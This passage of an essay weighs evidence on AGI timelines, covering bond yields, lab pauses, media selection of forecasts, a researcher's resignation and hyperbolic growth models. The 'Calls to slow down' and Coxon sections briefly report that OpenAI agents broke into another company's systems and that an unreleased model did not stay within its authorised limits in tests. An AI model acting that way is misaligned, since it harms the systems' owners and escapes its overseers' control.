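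There is some evidence for both halves of the argument. Using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) finds that higher expected growth is associated with higher long-term real interest rates. The evidence on extinction comes from how individuals respond to changes in their own life expectancy. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives, and people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Neither half has been tested under conditions close to those in question, because the world economy has never grown at 30% a year and no bond market has priced in a real risk of extinction.

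Nobody is certain about AGI, so Chow and colleagues also calculated how much various timelines should add to the 30-year real interest rate. They assumed a 15% chance that transformative AI would wipe out humanity and an 85% chance that it would bring economic growth of 30% a year.

| Chance of transformative AI | Percentage points added to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
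| 45% by 2043 (close to Cotra's 2022 forecast) | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 |

When they wrote, the American 30-year real interest rate was 1.6%, and real rates had never gone above 5% in their data. They concluded that investors were giving very little weight to transformative AI within ten years.

Rates have risen since. On 20 August 2026 the US Treasury sold 30-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest since it resumed selling them in 2010, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). YCharts' *10 Year Real Treasury Rate* lists the ten-year real rate at 2.36% in July. If AI had caused all of the roughly 1.4-point rise in the 30-year rate since the end of 2022, the rise would correspond to slightly more than a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. But Tipswatch attributes the 2026 increase mainly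 to an inflation shock, so AI probably didn't cause most of the rise. Either way, the rate is far below what an even chance by 2032 would require.

One objection is that rates may be low because bond traders have never considered AGI. In the discussion under *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a commenter says they read every analyst's report they could find on the value of AI and saw no serious consideration of AGI. Chow and colleagues reply that mispricing on this scale would be worth at least $1 trillion to anyone who noticed it, and traders look hard for much smaller sums.

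However, noticing it may not be enough. Private investors held about $17 trillion of US government bonds when Chow and colleagues wrote, so a fund the size of Aschenbrenner's amounts to less than a ten-thousandth of the market. A trader who bets on higher rates may have to wait years, and could run out of money first if rates fall. Winning may also be worth little, because the trader can't collect if AI kills everyone and will need the money least if AI makes everyone rich. Some people have made the bet anyway. Chow and colleagues mention that Paul Christiano had written publicly about betting against 30-year government bonds. Anyone who did so at the end of 2022 was right that rates would rise, though the rise probably had little to do with AI.

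The gains from AI might also go to too few people to move interest rates. If only a few thousand people expect to become very rich, everyone else will keep saving. Chow and colleagues answer that wealthy people have more influence on financial markets, and that the whole economy could not grow by 30% a year without widespread benefits. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a harder objection, that the effect depends on the kind of growth. Expecting more of the same goods weakens the motive to save, but expecting new goods can strengthen it. Someone who expects doctors in 2040 to sell a treatment that adds thirty healthy years has a strong reason to save.

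Bond yields have moved around AI news, but in the opposite direction from the one the formula suggests. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields fell mainly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their AGI date earlier.

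This makes it less likely that bond investors ignore AI, but it leaves their beliefs unclear. On the simplest model, each release made them expect slightly slower growth in consumption, or a slightly lower chance of extinction or unlimited abundance. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss explanations in which investors expect more growth. For example, AI's profits may go to rich households that save much of them, which would increase demand for safe bonds. Howard Kung and James Paron, who co-wrote *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, have explored the possibility that progress in AI improves the government's finances and so makes its debt safer. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) adds a puzzle, since yields fell around releases of models that companies kept to themselves but rose around releases of models that anyone could download.

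If good news about AI can lower interest rates, low rates don't rule out optimism about AI. The test still counts against the shortest timelines, because some other force would have to cancel a rise of 6.5 points or more. It is much weaker evidence against a forecast of, for example, a 20% chance by the 2040s. Share prices can't replace interest rates in this test because, even if AI raises companies' future profits, the higher interest rates that come with fast growth reduce what those profits are worth today.

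### Calls to slow down

A company that forecast early dates only to raise money would be unlikely to stop its own work. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. AI company employees had signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July. Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September, and Altman said he agreed.

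Critics answer that alarm is also advertising, because a company that says its model is almost too dangerous to release is also telling customers and investors that the model is powerful. The alarm didn't stop OpenAI from seeking money. Bloomberg reported the $1.4 trillion valuation one day after the news that the company had shelved its model.

What people stand to lose from each action helps to separate these explanations. Writing an essay risks little, and a call for the whole industry to slow down may even help the leading companies, since it would also slow the rivals trying to catch up. Employees who sign a letter risk more, because if it succeeds, slower progress could reduce the value of their shares. A company that shelves a finished product gives up sales while competitors keep theirs, so doing it for publicity would be expensive. However, OpenAI also had ordinary commercial reasons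 for caution. Its agents had broken into another company's systems in July, and a second incident like that could have cost it far more than a delayed release.

The pauses are therefore good evidence that money does not decide everything these companies do. They are much weaker evidence about timelines, because OpenAI stopped work over the behaviour of models it had already built, and an engineer who expects AGI in 2050 could support all of those decisions.

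## Does press attention favour the most dramatic forecasts?

A journalist writing about the future of AI can choose among hundreds of forecasts, and the most surprising one usually makes the best story. Choosing it can mislead readers even if every forecaster is honest and every article is accurate.

Suppose that in 2020 twenty forecasters each gave a median year for AGI, and that these years followed a bell curve centred on 2040 with a standard deviation of 8 years, so that about two-thirds fell between 2032 and 2048. The earliest of twenty such forecasts is on average 1.87 standard deviations, or 15 years, before the centre, which puts it near 2025. A reader who heard only that forecast would think experts expected AGI 15 years sooner than the typical expert did, even though nobody had exaggerated.

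Picking the most surprising forecast distorts coverage more as more people make forecasts. With the same bell curve, the earliest of five medians would fall near 2031, and the earliest of a hundred near 2020. A growing field therefore produces headlines with earlier and earlier dates even if typical opinion stays at 2040. A reader could correct for this by adding years to the reported date, but would need to know how many forecasts the journalist had passed over.

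An editor who chose forecasts only for surprise would not necessarily favour early dates. The latest of the twenty medians would fall near 2055, and printing it beside the earliest would give readers the right average but exaggerate the disagreement. Early dates probably get more attention because most people expect their lives to go on much as before, so "no AGI until 2055" gives them nothing they need to act on.

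### From a website to the vice president

*AI 2027* reached the White House in about seven weeks. Kokotajlo and his co-authors published it on 3 April 2025, on its own website with animated graphics. The same day, Dwarkesh Patel released a long podcast interview with Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, and Kevin Roose wrote about the project in the New York Times. In May, the Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for his podcast. A week later Douthat interviewed JD Vance, the American vice president, who said he had read the paper. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it became too dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well.

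Anyone who heard of the project learned the year in its title, but fewer people probably learned that the authors' median forecasts were all later. They disclosed this in a footnote on the front page, where readers could easily miss it, and Kokotajlo mentioned his longer timeline in interviews, including the one with Roose. He later explained that the group had finished its draft in December 2024 and that his timeline had lengthened by about a year since then.

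*AI 2027* was a vivid story with a well-known blogger among its authors, so its success doesn't prove that the press prefers early dates. Comparing it with an equally polished scenario set in 2045 would be a fairer test.

Some forecasts reach politicians without much help from journalists. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, acknowledged an "existential" risk from AI in 2023 after meeting the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, as a VentureBeat column noted at the time.

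### Elon Musk's moving date

In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI "smarter than any one human" would probably exist around the end of 2025. On 31 August 2026, 28 months later, he wrote on X that AI would be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, two years after his earlier date.

The March podcast *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* (Hendrix, 2026) opened with a clip of Elon Musk saying that AI might be smarter than any human "by the end of this year" and no later than the next. In September, Musk told the computer scientist François Chollet that AI would surpass people in every field by the end of 2027, or by 2028 at the latest, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (2026).

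Gary Marcus, the AGI sceptic, complains in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) that the media rarely confront Musk with his record of predictions. He says Musk has quietly pushed back the date of one of them. Musk's 2024 and August 2026 claims aren't quite the same, since the newer one leaves out physical work but covers every digital task. Musk also sounded surer in 2026, when he wrote that AI "will be able to" do the work, than in 2024, when he said "my guess" and "probably".

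Marcus's example was an article in The Information, a technology news site, which he says made no attempt to evaluate Musk's latest predictions. Two Indian reports on the August post partly support him. NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk's Bold Timeline* mentions that Musk has repeatedly made "bullish predictions" and says this one is only a forecast. The Free Press Journal's *'AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End'* describes his earlier predictions as "aggressive" and notes that nobody has independently verified the new one. These warnings would apply to any forecast, and neither report mentions that Musk had once named the end of 2025, a missed date that would have told readers something about his own record. Three articles are too few to show how common the omission is.

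Reporters could also have mentioned that Marcus twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars and that, by Marcus's account, Musk never replied. After Marcus rejected the 2024 prediction in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the stake to $10 million. To agree on a bet, Musk would have had to say what he meant by "smarter than any one human".

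Marcus is less convincing on Sam Altman. In an interview for TIME, Altman said that a year earlier he had not thought superintelligence was near, but that now it might be. Marcus objects that thirteen months earlier Altman had claimed GPT-5 could do anything a PhD could. But someone can believe a model works at PhD level and still think superintelligence is far off, so the interviewer didn't miss an obvious contradiction. Marcus does name journalists who push back, including Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, who challenged Musk, and Ronan Farrow, who challenged Altman in The New Yorker.

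### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives", and wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* the next day that the post had over 115 million views. By 13 September it had 169 million, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI, according to the software blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. Leike had jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, so seniority doesn't explain Coxon's larger audience.

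The post spread partly through people well known for other things. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı* lists the investor Bill Ackman, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang and the political commentator Krystal Ball among those who responded. The timing also helped. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* notes that, on the same day, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a famous mathematical problem. OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face two months earlier.

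Reporters emphasised Coxon's position. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* acknowledged that researchers had voiced the same fear for years, but said his warning was different because he had worked inside a leading laboratory. Mills reported that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and had left two months before his shares would have vested. He told her that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", although he still held shares in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he was sincere.

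In Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball found it odd that the resignation of Coxon, a junior researcher, had set off a political scramble when Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had made the same case in 2014. He was dismayed that journalists had asked so little about the basis for Coxon's claims, and thought they had assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, had supported Coxon and put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. Ball's example was the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September, when Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who had left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers, called this figure "not unreasonable" and the presenter Victoria Derbyshire answered, "Wow. Oh my god."

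Derbyshire could have asked how Hubinger arrived at 10%, or what period the estimate covered. The period needed checking because accounts of it differ. Ball gives it as the next decade, which runs to about 2036, while paddo gives it as this decade, which ends around 2030 and makes the danger seem much closer.

Ball quotes Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, who objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She thinks interviewers are in awe of people from the industry, whether those people promise paradise or predict doom, and ignore critics or confine them to a "sceptics box". She wants journalists to draw on many other kinds of expertise.

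Coxon made two claims that call for different expertise. He was well placed to report what his colleagues believed, and Hubinger's reply supports him, though two people can't show how widespread the belief was. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic had no plan yet. Whether AI could kill everyone by 2030 depends on much besides training models, including how governments would react and what a hostile system could do in the physical world. Three years of training models gives a researcher some knowledge of how AI is developed, but little of these other factors.

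### Whom journalists quote

Bender's complaint is about sources, and an older British study supports part of it. Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate*, from 2018, examined eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream news outlets. Companies supplied more of the sources than any other group. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. The study is weak evidence about whom reporters ask in 2026 about when AGI will arrive, because it predates ChatGPT by four years and much of the coverage was product news, for which reporters naturally quote company spokespeople.

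Newer research describes the outlets and the tone of their coverage. About a quarter of the 7,983 articles in the American part of the sample for *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) came from Forbes, Fortune and Business Insider. Their readers want to know about companies, which gives reporters a reason to quote executives, but the number of articles doesn't show whom they quoted.

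Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used language models to label the tone and moral of 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They also labelled 4,000 articles from the same search that weren't mainly about AI. North American articles on AI drew cautionary lessons more often than those from elsewhere, by 15 percentage points. But the gap fell to 5 points once Piper and Pearman allowed for the gloomier tone of North American news in general. A North American article had a 33% chance of being negative if it was about AI and a 41% chance if it wasn't.

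These results are evidence against the idea that American newspapers cover AI with more alarm than other subjects. They don't show whether the newspapers prefer forecasts with early dates, because an optimistic article can repeat Musk's prediction as easily as an alarming one. The data also end two years before Coxon resigned.

### Dismissals and unlikely warnings

Critics of the industry get coverage too. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, the Seattle television station KIRO 7 asked Bender for her view, and its report, *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026), led with her argument that hype distracts people from harm AI is already doing. The same month, she complained in El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026) that the media only ask whether the super-machines are good or bad and that nobody looks for a middle position. But she doesn't hold a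 middle position herself. She called the talk of all-powerful machines a fantasy meant to sell the technology, and the Spanish title of her book with Alex Hanna translates as "The AI Swindle". Confident dismissals make good headlines for the same reason confident prophecies do, and someone who thinks AGI might or might not come in the 2040s is less likely to get on television.

Marcus's appearance on Fox Business in October 2026 suggests that drama can matter more to producers than which side a guest is on. The headline *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) presents one of the best-known sceptics about AGI as someone making an alarming prediction.

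A forecast can deserve front-page coverage even if the event it describes is unlikely. If engineers think a dam has a 10% chance of failing this winter, newspapers should warn the people living below it, even though the dam will probably hold. The same reasoning supports coverage of a 10% chance of catastrophe from AI by 2030. But if newspapers reported twenty separate warnings like these, and every 10% estimate was accurate, about eighteen of the disasters would not happen, and readers who had not seen the probabilities would remember those warnings as false alarms.

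This defence justifies covering early warnings, but not the amount of coverage they get. An editor who weighed each forecast by its probability and the harm involved would give some space to forecasts of early dates, even unlikely ones. Editors and social media users who pass on whatever surprises them would give those forecasts the right amount of space only by chance, and might give them ten times too much, or too little.

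### Does coverage change experts' own forecasts?

Selective coverage misleads readers about expert opinion. It would also distort the forecasts themselves if experts learned their colleagues' views from the same headlines. Suppose one of the twenty forecasters in 2020 would say 2045 based on her own evidence, but gives a quarter of the weight to what she thinks her colleagues expect. If she knows that the typical colleague says 2040, she will forecast about 2044. If she has read only about the earliest forecast and thinks the typical colleague says 2025, she will forecast 2040. A journalist's choice of story would have moved her forecast nearly four years earlier, and researchers would count it as independent evidence in the next survey of experts.

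There is very little evidence that this happens. Kokotajlo's timeline lengthened in 2025, when *AI 2027* was getting most of its publicity, so the attention did not push its lead author towards earlier dates. But authors know the reasons for their own forecasts and rely less on the news than their readers do. Members of the public rely on the news more than experts do, yet their view of AI's importance hardly changed in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which suggests that headlines have a weak effect on what people themselves expect. The panel result doesn't show what people think experts expect, and someone can believe that experts predict 2027 without agreeing with them.

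Coverage could also add to the selection effect in AI safety work, if alarming stories draw in people who already expect AGI soon.

An experiment could measure how headlines directly affect experts' forecasts. Researchers would randomly split a few hundred AI experts into two groups, then show one group a week of real headlines and the other the full distribution of forecasts from a recent survey. They would then ask each expert for their own timeline and their guess at a typical colleague's. If the headlines changed only the guesses, press attention would be distorting only what experts believe about one another's forecasts. If the headlines also shortened the experts' own timelines, press attention would be one of the causes of short forecasts.

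## Does the long history of economic growth point to an explosion?

Economic growth models appeal to AI forecasters mainly because they can be built from historical population and output alone, without opinions about AI that colleagues, investors and reporters may have influenced. If such a model also predicted a huge change this century, it would be separate evidence for one.

The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for the best-known work of this kind. It wanted a timeline to help it choose between AI and other causes, according to Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021). Ajeya Cotra, who then worked there, had defined transformative AI as AI that makes world output grow by 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the recent rate. She gave it about a 50% chance by 2050 and an 80% chance by 2100. In a post for Open Philanthropy,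 her colleague Tom Davidson explained that strong economic reasons to expect growth of about 3% a year until 2100 would rule out transformative AI this century.

In June 2020, another colleague, David Roodman, published a model of 12,000 years of economic growth, so the check on the foundation's forecasts came from inside the foundation. But Roodman built on decades-old academic work, most of which had nothing to do with AI.

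### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which covers a million years, starts from two assumptions. The first is that a larger population improves technology faster, because each person has the same chance of inventing something and everyone can use an invention once it exists. The second is that population grows to whatever size the available technology can feed. Together these assumptions form a loop in which a larger population invents more, and the improved technology lets the population grow further.

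The loop implies that a population twice as large should grow twice as fast in percentage terms. Kremer's figures roughly fit this. In his data, the population was 4 million in 10,000 BC and was growing by less than 0.005% a year. By 1960 it was 3 billion and was growing by 2% a year. Population had risen about 750-fold and its growth rate about 450-fold.

Kremer also compared five regions that had no contact with one another for thousands of years. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BC. The probability of such a match by chance is one in 120, but the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals, so population may not be the reason for the match.

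Hanson (2000) instead described history as a sequence of eras, using estimates of world output. Growth is steady within each era but much faster than in the era before. Extrapolating from the few past jumps, Hanson suggested that output in the next era might double in days or weeks.

### An equation that reaches infinity

Under ordinary exponential growth, an economy that grows by 3% this year grows by 3% next year as well. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises as the economy gets bigger:

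growth rate = s × Y^B

Here Y is output, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on output. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, as in Kremer's simplest model, doubling output doubles the growth rate. If B is 0.5, output has to quadruple for the growth rate to double.

Whenever B is above zero, the equation reaches infinite output at a finite date. If g is today's growth rate, the wait is:

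years to infinity = 1 / (B × g)

The formula follows from how the growth rate changes. Output grows at the rate g, so Y^B grows at B times that rate, and so does g itself. This means 1/g falls by B every year. If growth is 2% and B is 0.5, 1/g starts at 50, falls by 0.5 a year, and reaches zero after 100 years, when the growth rate becomes infinite.

Under the equation, the growth rate takes 50 years to rise from 2% to 4%, then only 25 to reach 8% and 12.5 to reach 16%. Someone who applies the equation to a slow-growing economy may therefore see little change for decades and still expect an explosion.

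Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a calculation like this for population in 1960. They said the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date Roodman takes as a joke. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

### Roodman's model

Kremer had studied population, but Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, chose output because he thought it a better sign of a society's capacity to innovate. In 1990 dollars, output in his main series rises from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019. The first figure is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year.

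Roodman's equation has the same hyperbolic core, but he added a random term, using mathematics economists developed to price financial options. A plague or an early invention can push output off its path, and because growth depends on output, the change also affects later growth. He ran the model 10,000 times from 10,000 BC to produce alternative histories. In some, the economy takes off thousands of years early, and in others it still hasn't taken off by the year 5000. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these histories.

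In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the technical paper behind the post, Roodman (2020) estimates B at 0.55. Starting from 2019 output, the model gives a 50% chance of growth of at least 30% a year by 2043, and a median date of 2047 for infinite output. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make an explosion possible but not certain, but the calculated chance that it never happens was one in 10^69.

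That tiny probability holds only if the equation is correct, as does Roodman's 95% confidence range of 16 years either side of 2047. The range accounts for the randomness of history and uncertainty in the model's constants, but not for the chance that growth follows some other equation. A reader who took it as the full uncertainty about an economic explosion would be badly overconfident.

Roodman instead asked what to make of the fact that "good models of the past project an impossible future". He suggested that an infinity is a sign that something the model leaves out has become important. For example, new inventions take time to spread, and production uses up natural resources. When he added resources to a related model, output shot up and then collapsed. He concluded that the human economy may be less stable than it looks, in either direction, and that if growth explodes again, AI is the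 most plausible cause.

He also reported where the model fits badly. When he used only data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, so the model poorly predicted the Industrial Revolution. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

The choice of data also affects the date. Roodman got a median of 2175 from population alone. With income per person, the model failed altogether, since its typical history exploded before 6600 BC. When he ended the output series in 2000, the median was 2031. Adding the data through 2019 moved it to 2047, so the predicted explosion was 31 years away in 2000 and 28 years away in 2019.

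### Where the early date comes from

Davidson found that the model gave such an early date because it overestimated current growth. Even with data up to 2019, its median prediction for growth in 2020 was 7%. The richest economies had recently been growing by about 2% a year, and the world as a whole by about 3.5%.

The model makes this mistake because it predicts growth from the size of the economy and ignores its recent growth rate. The long record suggests that bigger economies grow faster, and the world economy was far bigger in 2020 than for most of the twentieth century. The model therefore predicts faster growth than in the twentieth century, but growth did not speed up.

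Starting the model at 7% growth makes explosive growth arrive much sooner. Growth has to rise 3.5-fold to get from 2% to 7%, and another 3.5-fold rise takes it to about 24%, which is close to explosive. Starting at 7% therefore skips half the distance, measured in multiples, and most of the time. With B at 0.5, the equation gives about 71 years for growth to go from 2% to 7%, but only about 20 more to reach 24%.

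The table compares three starting points. The middle columns use the simple equation with B at 0.5. The last column gives Davidson's results from Roodman's full model, first unchanged and then with two rough adjustments that forced it to start at a lower rate.

| Growth in 2020 | Years to infinity | Years to 30% growth | Median year of 30% growth in the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 29 | 22 | 2043 |
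| 3.5% | 57 | 50 | About 2075 |
| 2% | 100 | 93 | 2110 or later |

Davidson did not claim that the later dates were better forecasts, because recent growth may have been unusually slow. The 3.5% row is the fairest comparison for a model of world output. But part of that growth comes from poorer countries catching up with richer ones, which can't continue forever, so 2% may be a better guide to the long run. Correcting the growth rate to either figure delays the predicted explosion by at least three decades.

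### How much do we know about ancient growth?

Ben Garfinkel, another researcher interested in AI and the long-term future, questioned the data in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC back to a single speculative paragraph in a population atlas that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones had published decades earlier. McEvedy and Jones joked that they did "not often" pull numbers out of the sky.

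Roodman used the same atlas. For most dates before 1500 he had no direct figures for income, so he assumed that it rose and fell with population. His ancient output series is therefore largely derived from population figures. It also shows income per person falling between 1300 and 1400, when historians think the Black Death made surviving Europeans richer.

Kremer's study and three others relied largely on the same guesses about the ancient world. The economist Brad De Long used Kremer's population growth rates to estimate ancient output, and Hanson relied mainly on De Long's figures, which AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also used. Like Kremer, AI Impacts found that growth rates rose roughly in line with the size of the economy.

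A modest error in one of those guesses can reverse the pattern. Kremer's table lists a world population of 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, average growth rose from 0.037% a year before AD 1 to 0.061% a year afterwards, as the hyperbolic theory predicts. But if the population in AD 1 was really 255 million, one and a half times Kremer's figure, growth fell from 0.042% to 0.034%. An error that large is quite possible, since Roodman used an uncertainty range of plus or minus 75% for AD 1.

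Roodman tested his model by moving all the ancient figures up or down together by their estimated uncertainty, and the median date of the explosion ranged only from 2043 to 2050. This suggests that the date isn't very sensitive to errors that all run in the same direction. But he didn't test what happens if some figures are too high and others too low, and the test doesn't show whether a single curve is the right shape.

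Everyone agrees that growth was very slow before the Industrial Revolution and much faster after it. This could be the latest part of a smooth acceleration that began with farming, or a one-off change from low growth to high growth. Garfinkel's main objection is that a one-off change fits the evidence at least as well, and that the best archaeological data count slightly against the smooth curve. Davidson believes that the loop between people and ideas played an important part, but he acknowledges in his post for Open Philanthropy that most papers on long-run growth emphasise a one-off change. The explanations in those papers give less reason to expect AI to speed growth up again.

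Paul Christiano defended the smooth curve in a reply to Garfinkel. He accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too unreliable to use, but said that discarding them removed only one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration. The main alternative, three eras of steady growth, has more adjustable parameters, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong. Yet it fits poorly after 1500, when the data are best. In Kremer's table, population growth rises from about 0.25% a year after 1500 to 0.45% after 1750 and 1.8% after 1950. That looks more like a long acceleration than a sudden switch, although a single transition that took several centuries would look much the same.

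Roodman mostly sided with Christiano. In the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he pointed out that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether B equals 1, while any value above zero eventually produces an explosion. He added that Hanson's separate eras also lead to an explosion if each new era arrives sooner and grows faster. But he found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are in the past. He also wrote that the data were so bad that it wasn't obvious elaborate mathematics gave more insight than informal argument.

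The disagreement over the shape of past growth matters a great deal for AI timelines. If growth follows a smooth curve, forecasters can extrapolate it to a date for the explosion. If growth has instead jumped two or three times in 12,000 years, the record shows that jumps can happen but helps very little in predicting when the next one will come.

### Why growth stopped accelerating

The hyperbolic equation fits the data from the past two centuries worst, although those data are the most reliable. Income per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, and growth in the richest countries has not accelerated since about 1900. World growth rose until about 1960, largely because poorer countries were catching up, but it has slowed since. The blog Slate Star Codex, which introduced many rationalists to the argument for an explosion, acknowledged this problem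 in the title of its post, *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*.

Defenders of the historical argument reply that the loop broke at the link between output and population. Until the late nineteenth century, extra output mostly allowed more people to survive. From about 1880, families in richer countries had fewer children even as their incomes rose. New ideas then made people richer instead of more numerous, so the number of inventors no longer rose to match. Kremer had already included something similar in the fuller version of his model, in which population growth slows once incomes are high enough.

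The world has several times as many people as it had in 1880, so if more people means more ideas, growth should have sped up. Davidson argues that it didn't because ideas become harder to find. If each improvement takes more research than the last, keeping growth steady requires more and more researchers. This also weakens Roodman's argument that economists can explain accelerating growth more easily than constant growth, which they usually have to assume. Davidson replies that a rising number of researchers, combined with ideas that are harder to find, explains constant growth fairly well. Under the same theory, growth will gradually slow if population levels off, as most demographers expect.

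AI could restore the link between economic output and the number of inventors, which existed when most people were farmers. If AI systems could do research and run businesses as well as people, new ideas would lead to better software, cheaper computers and more wealth to spend on them. This would make it possible to run more AI workers, who would produce more ideas. An acceleration is therefore a reasonable possibility, and 3% growth is not a law of economics.

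But if this reply is right and the loop broke in about 1880, Roodman's model can't predict when it will start again, because the model assumes it never stopped. That depends on when AI can replace human workers, which the growth models were supposed to help predict. Davidson concluded that Roodman's model deserves little weight in AI timelines. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, who had asked Davidson to investigate explosive growth, called the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

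History also can't show how quickly growth would accelerate once the loop was working again. Suppose AI workers restored it in 2040, when the world economy was growing by 3% a year. With B at 0.5, the equation would reach infinity 67 years later, in 2107. But the historical value of B comes from a world in which new inventors took about twenty years to grow up, whereas companies can copy an AI system as soon as they have computers to run it on. If B were 2, the equation would reach infinity in 2057. If important parts of research still needed people, B might be close to zero and growth might hardly accelerate. To predict when an explosion would happen, a forecaster needs both the year the loop restarts and the new value of B, and evidence for either has to come from AI itself.

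## Can automating research make growth explode?

Better technology makes more research possible, but each improvement tends to be harder to find than the one before. If AI restored the loop between output and new ideas, whether growth exploded would depend on which effect was stronger.

### The idea production function

Economists compare these effects with an idea production function, an equation for how fast technology improves given the research effort and the stock of past ideas. Leaving out a constant, a simple version is:

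improvement per year = A^p × R^q

Here A is the level of technology and R is research effort. The exponent q measures how much extra researchers help. If q is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If q is lower, they make less than twice as much, perhaps because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent p measures how past ideas affect the search for new ones. If p is 1, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at a steady percentage rate. If p is below 1, the percentage gain from the same number of researchers shrinks every year.

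Suppose that AI systems do all the research, and that AI twice as good lets the same computers do twice as much of it. R then rises in step with A, and the equation becomes:

improvement per year = A^(p + q)

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, A^(p + q − 1). If p + q is above 1, the growth rate rises as technology improves. This is the hyperbolic pattern Roodman fitted to economic history, with p + q − 1 in place of B. Each doubling of A takes 2^−(p + q − 1) times as long as the last.

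If p + q is 1.2, that factor is 0.87. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 0.87 years and the third 0.76, and infinitely many doublings fit into 7.7 years. If p + q is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and technology never reaches infinity.

| p + q | Each doubling, compared with the last | Years for ten doublings, if the first takes one year | Years to infinity |
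|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| 1.02 | 1.4% shorter | 9.4 | 73 |
| 1 | The same | 10 | Never |
| 0.98 | 1.4% longer | 10.7 | Never |
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 20.2 | Never |

Growth explodes in the row for p + q = 1.02 and slows down in the row for 0.98, yet the two reach a thousandfold improvement (ten doublings) only about 15 months apart. Proof that p + q is slightly below 1 would therefore rule out an infinity but not a decade of extraordinary progress. Even at 1.02, the infinity is 73 years away. The length of the first doubling matters just as much, and the equation doesn't supply it.

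### Ideas that get harder to find

Researchers find it hard to measure p and q separately, but easier to measure the ratio q / (1 − p), which is the number of times technology doubles in the long run for each doubling of research effort. If p is below 1, then p + q is above 1 exactly when this ratio is above 1.

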